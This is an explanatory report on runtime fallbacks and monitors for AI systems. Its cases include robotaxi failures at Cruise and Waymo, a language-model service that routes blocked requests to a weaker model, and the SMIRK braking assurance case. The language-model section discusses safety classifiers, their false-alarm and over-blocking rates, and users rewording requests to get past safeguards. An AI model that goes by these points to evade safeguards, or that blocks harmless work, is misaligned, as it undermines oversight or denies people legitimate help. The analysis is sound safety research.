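In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi classified the accident as a side-impact collision and continued its fallback by beginning to pull over while she was pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 m) and severely injured her.

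CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that engineers from the consultancy Exponent found behind this decision. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

Pulling over makes sense after many minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but pulling over is extremely dangerous if someone is under the car. The proof for *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that the fallback is safe in the current state, which was not true here. The car also relied on its perception to choose between stopping and pulling over, so a perception error could lead to the wrong fallback.

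If engineers consider dragging a person 10,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a while, a car should pull over after a collision only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. Even if the label "side impact" is usually right, that is not enough to show the chance is this low. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision in which it might have hit a person, until someone has checked. This would require people to check promptly, and the car would sometimes block traffic.

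### Waymo: many requests at the same moment

When a Waymo robotaxi is uncertain, it can stop and request confirmation from a remote worker, who is usually available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and disabled traffic signals. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

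Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of one power cut. The power cut also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes one minute to answer. If every car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving, about ten requests arrive each minute, and the workers can handle 20. Then a power cut makes each car ask once every 20 minutes of driving. At first, 50 requests arrive each minute, so cars start to queue. The queue grows until only 400 cars are still driving, because they make 20 requests a minute, which the workers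 can handle. The other 600 stand still, and each waits about half an hour for an answer.

| Remote workers | Cars driving | Cars waiting or being helped | Time until the answer is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 400 | 13 minutes |
| 40 | 800 | 200 | 5 minutes |

In the example, each car is no less safe than before, and each request is reasonable. The fallback fails because the requests share a cause, just as errors in redundant AI models can share one. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem. Engineers have to decide how many cars may need help at once and what a car should do if nobody answers.

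According to a summary of a city hearing on the disruption by SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed answers to its hotline for first responders. City officials and the company agreed that they rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

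Some robotaxis also blocked one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the car and its remote worker treat each case separately. In the queue example, the remote worker's answer would then not be enough to get a car moving.

Philip Koopman, the critic of staged deployment, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who directs a centre at George Mason University, argued that regulators should regulate how companies use remote assistance. Both views extend the safety requirement from the car to the staff and the fleet, which matters because a robotaxi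 that has stopped safely can still block an ambulance.

### Sending requests to a weaker language model

A language-model service can switch to a fallback model and still answer the user. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block some requests, and advised customers who build software on the model to send blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists three blocked areas: techniques for attacking computer systems, laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms in biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking.

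Here the fallback is another, weaker AI model, which can also make mistakes. By contrast, a Simplex backup keeps a system safe because engineers have verified it. The weaker model reduces the risk only if it is less able to help with something dangerous, so its answer could still be harmful or wrong.

Anthropic describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports, citing Anthropic's early data, that fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts all fallbacks, not just false alarms. If one session in 1,000 were dangerous, and the safeguards caught every such session while acting in 5% of all sessions, 49 of every 50 interventions would be false alarms. The share of dangerous sessions is unknown, so the true proportion of false alarms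 could be quite different.

An average over all sessions also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. If the blocked questions were about as hard as the rest, the safeguard blocked around 40% of them. The drop in accuracy overstates the loss for a customer who uses the fallback, because Opus 4.8 would answer some of the blocked questions correctly.

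Another benchmark in the same article included the fallback's answers. It tested models as agents on practical tasks:

| Model handling the tasks | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it handled itself | 22.8% |
| Opus 4.8, tasks diverted from Fable 5 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5 with the fallback, all tasks | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone, tasks that Fable 5 handled itself | 15.8% |

If the combined figure is a simple average over tasks, the safeguard diverted about 15% of them. The fallback then lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points, assuming Fable 5 would have done as well on the diverted tasks as on the others. However, a biologist whose requests are all diverted gets every answer from Opus 4.8.

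The benefit of blocking requests is harder to measure than the drawbacks. Engineers can calculate where a diving aircraft would have crashed, but they usually cannot tell whether someone whose request was blocked would have caused harm. People can also change their requests to get past a safeguard, while the terrain that Auto GCAS avoids does not change in response. Anthropic says one reason it charges for some blocked requests is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A low rate of detected misuse could therefore mean that few people attempt it or that successful attempts go unnoticed.

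### Few activations and incomplete accounts

A fallback can be widely installed and still have almost no record of use. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency of Autoland, a system that can land an aircraft automatically. That activation succeeded, but one success in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Installing Autoland in more aircraft would not change this until it was used in another emergency, so confidence in it must come mainly from its design and tests.

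A crash rate for a robotaxi fleet covers far more events, but it measures the whole vehicle. A low rate could result from good driving by the AI, easy routes or an effective fallback. Engineers who want to assess the fallback need to know how often it acted, whether it needed to and what happened afterwards. Crash rates also leave out much of the harm from the San Francisco power cut, because they don't count events such as a car blocking an ambulance.

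A fair comparison between a robotaxi service and human drivers would cover the same streets, times and weather, and would count injuries in the same way. Otherwise a company could improve its relative safety figure by choosing easier streets. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, but that total does not match a robotaxi service's conditions because it includes deaths on motorways and country roads, in bad weather and in crashes involving drunk drivers.

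Companies also control much of the information about their failures. In early communications with some regulators, Cruise said that its car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that the car had then dragged her. Anyone who relied on that account would have recorded the fallback as successful.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed the company's conduct. According to Cruise, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings the day after the crash. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report says nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.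 Luu read five news stories about the report and skimmed the report itself, and suspected that the writers of four of the stories had not read it.

Engineers also keep changing the software. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber made extensive changes to its self-driving system after the Arizona crash, so the crash record no longer described the version in use. By September 2026, Anthropic's help pages listed a further check, on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same switching for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A false alarm rate measured in June might not apply to any of these later safeguards.

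Earlier evidence about a guard remains more useful when the guard is independent of the component. If the Air Force replaced a pilot with an AI model, Auto GCAS would still use the same terrain map and pull-up, but engineers would need new data on how often the model flew towards the ground and in what kinds of dive.

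## Practitioner studies, assurance cases and formal standards

Fallbacks like the automatic pull-up in Auto GCAS have a long history in aviation, but they are missing from a review of how engineers design software with AI components. *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems* (Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab, 2025) draws on 206 sources and lists 11 quality attributes, such as reliability and fairness, and 16 architectural tactics, which are general design decisions meant to improve a particular attribute. The two tactics closest to monitoring are human-in-the-loop, in which a person watches the system and corrects it, and intrusion detection, which looks for attacks and anomalies.

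The review also records side effects. Keeping a human in the loop mostly improves the other attributes it affects, but its effect on security is mixed because people are unpredictable. Intrusion detection improves reliability and data quality as well as security, but it uses computing power and makes the system harder to explain. The review has no separate entry for false alarms. Resource efficiency covers only hardware, so it would leave out the work of remote operators.

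Indykov and colleagues' method may partly explain why fallbacks are missing from their list. They looked for tactics that improve particular attributes, and they treated safety as part of reliability. A car that stops whenever its detector is unsure is safe but unreliable, so their scheme has no obvious place for this tactic. Four engineers from Swedish AI companies checked the list, and the only missing tactic they named was code versioning.

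Companies do use fallbacks, but often to handle missing data or outages rather than wrong predictions. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) cites studies in which professionals described fallback models as an emerging pattern. For example, a fraud detector might use a customer's purchase history and data about their phone. If the phone data stop arriving, a second model trained without them can take over with its own usual accuracy. Ordinary software can detect this kind of failure, but it is much harder to know when to switch if the data look normal and the model is wrong.

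### Thresholds and human checks in practice

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had encountered problems in live systems. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still monitored by hand because the tools were too complex or did not fit their needs. Respondents found alert thresholds hard to set and frequent alerts tiring. More than half had three years' experience or less with such systems, and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the results may not apply to a carmaker's safety department.

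The survey summarises two earlier studies that suggest the problem is widespread. One surveyed 188 practitioners and found that most models in service had no monitoring. In the other, which used interviews about safety-critical systems, ten practitioners complained that runtime checks were unclear and that safety standards lacked guidance on monitoring.

Teams that deploy language-model agents often take the simpler approach of limiting how long the agent works alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 68% of agents in service take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step had an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 18% over ten steps and 64% over 50. Engineers can set such a limit without understanding the model, but the person still has to notice the error. Agents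 have improved considerably since the study, so the share with such short limits may have fallen.

Few researchers or vendors have tested whether their monitors work in service. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, more than half of them from outside the academic literature. Of the 78 that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. The tools largely automate detecting problems, but people still do much of the configuring of monitors, investigating of alerts and responding to them. Relying on people to investigate can work for sales forecasting but is too slow for emergency braking.

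### The SMIRK assurance case

Borg and colleagues published the complete assurance case for the AI component of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system. An assurance case is the structured argument and evidence that a component meets its requirements. Such openness is rare, perhaps partly because of liability. The researchers found industry partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest they were responsible for the system.

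The case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York with six stages and 34 required documents. The system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the AI component, which must recognise pedestrians on a collision course and reject inputs that do not resemble the training data.

The evidence comes from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight different pedestrian figures and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The training, internal test and final verification images each used different figures. A separate company ran the final verification, using images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

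The case also documents how the team chose its thresholds. They set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 because this kept false detections within the target of one per 1,000 images on validation data. The rate was 4.2 per 1,000 on the internal test images and 2.1 on the verification images. The monitor, an autoencoder, rejects an object if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The team chose this value so that the number of rejections roughly matched the number of non-pedestrian objects in the validation data. They switched the monitor off within 10 m because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range.

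The table shows the verification results.

| Requirement | Target | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

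On its own, the detector misses only the target for false detections, so the claim that SMIRK avoids braking for "ghosts" depends on the monitor. The claims about recognising pedestrians are based on tests of the detector, and adding the monitor weakens them. In the last row, the combined system misses its target, but the researchers compared the result with a limit of 3% and counted it as a pass.

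Within 80 m, the monitor removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. The correct ones were all of people less than 50 m away, and 2,546 were of the construction worker. None of the people in the training data wore work clothes, so the monitor may have worked as its designers intended by rejecting an unfamiliar appearance, even though the detector had recognised the person.

The average conceals the miss rate for the worker. Every figure appeared in the same scenarios, so the worker accounts for about a third of the images within 50 m. The published counts imply that the combined system missed the worker in 8% to 9% of those images, which is above the 7% limit. The system met the targets for children, whom the researchers checked separately and considered the most difficult group.

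The tests did not include a driver, so the driver's ability to brake when the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian remains an assumption. The operating conditions are also largely assumed. An early version of the monitor examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out the simple shapes. The final version examines only the detected object, so it lost most of its ability to detect nightfall and fog.

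The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. Full braking should have slowed the car much more in the roughly one second before impact, and the researchers do not explain why it did not. Both collisions count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake.

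SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. This is weak evidence about real roads, where objects other than pedestrians are far more varied. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator particularly limits this part of the case.

### Why confidence in the argument can be low

Burton and Herd examine how such arguments can fail in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). Let F(x) be 1 if the component breaks its requirement on input x and 0 otherwise, and let P(x) be the probability of meeting that input in use. The failure rate in service is

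Σ P(x) · F(x),

but engineers can only measure

(1/N) · Σ F(xⱼ)

over N test inputs, each of which counts equally. The two can differ because nobody knows P(x) for a complex environment such as a road. SMIRK's verification images contain three figures in equal numbers, which gives a miss rate of 3.2% within 50 m. Beside roadworks, where nearly everyone on foot may be a construction worker, the same system would miss more than 8%.

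Burton and Herd distinguish four levels of uncertainty, adapted from work in economics. The first is randomness in the world, and the second is statistical confidence in a measured rate. The third is whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth is whether engineers understand the situation well enough to know what to measure. More data of the same kind help mainly with the second. SMIRK's verification set has more than 200,000 images, but the third level remains a problem because every image of a construction worker shows the same digital figure.

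They apply this analysis to monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs and find three weaknesses:

- Engineers cannot define an unfamiliar input without first defining a familiar one, and nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian.
- Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so the evidence comes from artificial examples that may not be representative.
- Even a good monitor may have little effect on the overall failure rate if most of the component's errors have other causes.

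They suggest simplifying the requirement, for example by detecting every obstacle whether or not it is human, as the lidar guard of *Perception Simplex* did. They also recommend stricter limits on where the system operates, dedicated tests, and repeated review as experience accumulates. Operators could then relax the limits if the evidence supports the argument, or withdraw the system if it does not.

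Some researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole argument. Burton and Herd object that the inputs to such calculations are uncertain and subjective. Their framework also relies on expert judgement, and they do not test whether systems with better-rated arguments fail less often. The framework is most useful for finding claims that need more evidence.

### What standards and law accept

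Standards bodies and regulators differ in how much they let a safeguard make up for a component that nobody can explain. The table compares six documents, all voluntary or advisory except the EU AI Act. A regulator or customer may still ask a company to follow the others.

| Document | Scope | Version | Opaque component behind a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft with complex functions | 2021 | Accepted if the safeguard itself is assured |
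| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | 2024 | Described as one option |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | December 2024 | Accepted as part of a wider argument |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles without a human driver | Third edition, 2023 | Accepted if the safety case supports it |
| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in European aviation | Issue 2, March 2024 | Accepted to cover remaining risk |
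| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Adopted in 2024 | Permitted but not prescribed |

ASTM F3269 goes furthest, describing an arrangement much like Simplex. Engineers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard requires, but the complex function they guard need not meet that level. SMIRK's safeguard would be hard to defend on this basis, because its main monitor is a trained network with a substantial error rate.

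EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects more evidence about the component. Its concept paper acknowledges that engineers may be unable to understand the component's inner workings well enough, and treats supervising the AI's function as a way to reduce the remaining risk. Even with this supervision, applicants need evidence about the training data and the learning process. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

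Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that authorities in aviation, nuclear power and space have converged on placing learned components behind independent checks. They work for a company that builds such a system. In their summary, they write that guidance "now requires" this pattern, but their detailed account is more cautious. The sources include a gap assessment, a proposed rule, concept papers, research articles and a joint aviation standard that SAE and EUROCAE are still developing. These show broad agreement among experts but do not create a legal duty.

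ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also considers how a product uses the AI. Even a component in the third class can be part of a product if engineers isolate it well enough from the functions that keep people safe. Scheerer's four classes instead concern when engineers can give an assurance about a particular requirement.

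For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 treats a safeguard as one measure alongside work on data, training and testing. Nolte and colleagues point out that its process starts only after engineers have analysed the whole vehicle and written the system-level requirements. Engineers must then trace those requirements down to the AI component, but the specification gives no particular method for doing so. The SMIRK team would therefore still have to use their own reasoning to derive a 93% recognition rate from "brake if and only if a collision is imminent".

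Under UL 4600, the developer presents a safety case that covers a long list of hazards and common mistakes, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard does not prescribe a particular design. A verified brake around an opaque network could be a central part of the safety case, but the developer would also have to address every hazard the brake cannot detect. The developer could not fall back on leaving control with the driver, as SMIRK does.

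Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not make a fallback compulsory in every case. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Act does not require anyone to explain a model's internal workings in full.

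These duties do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves mainly to the laws for those sectors. For other systems, the text adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text gives the dates that apply.
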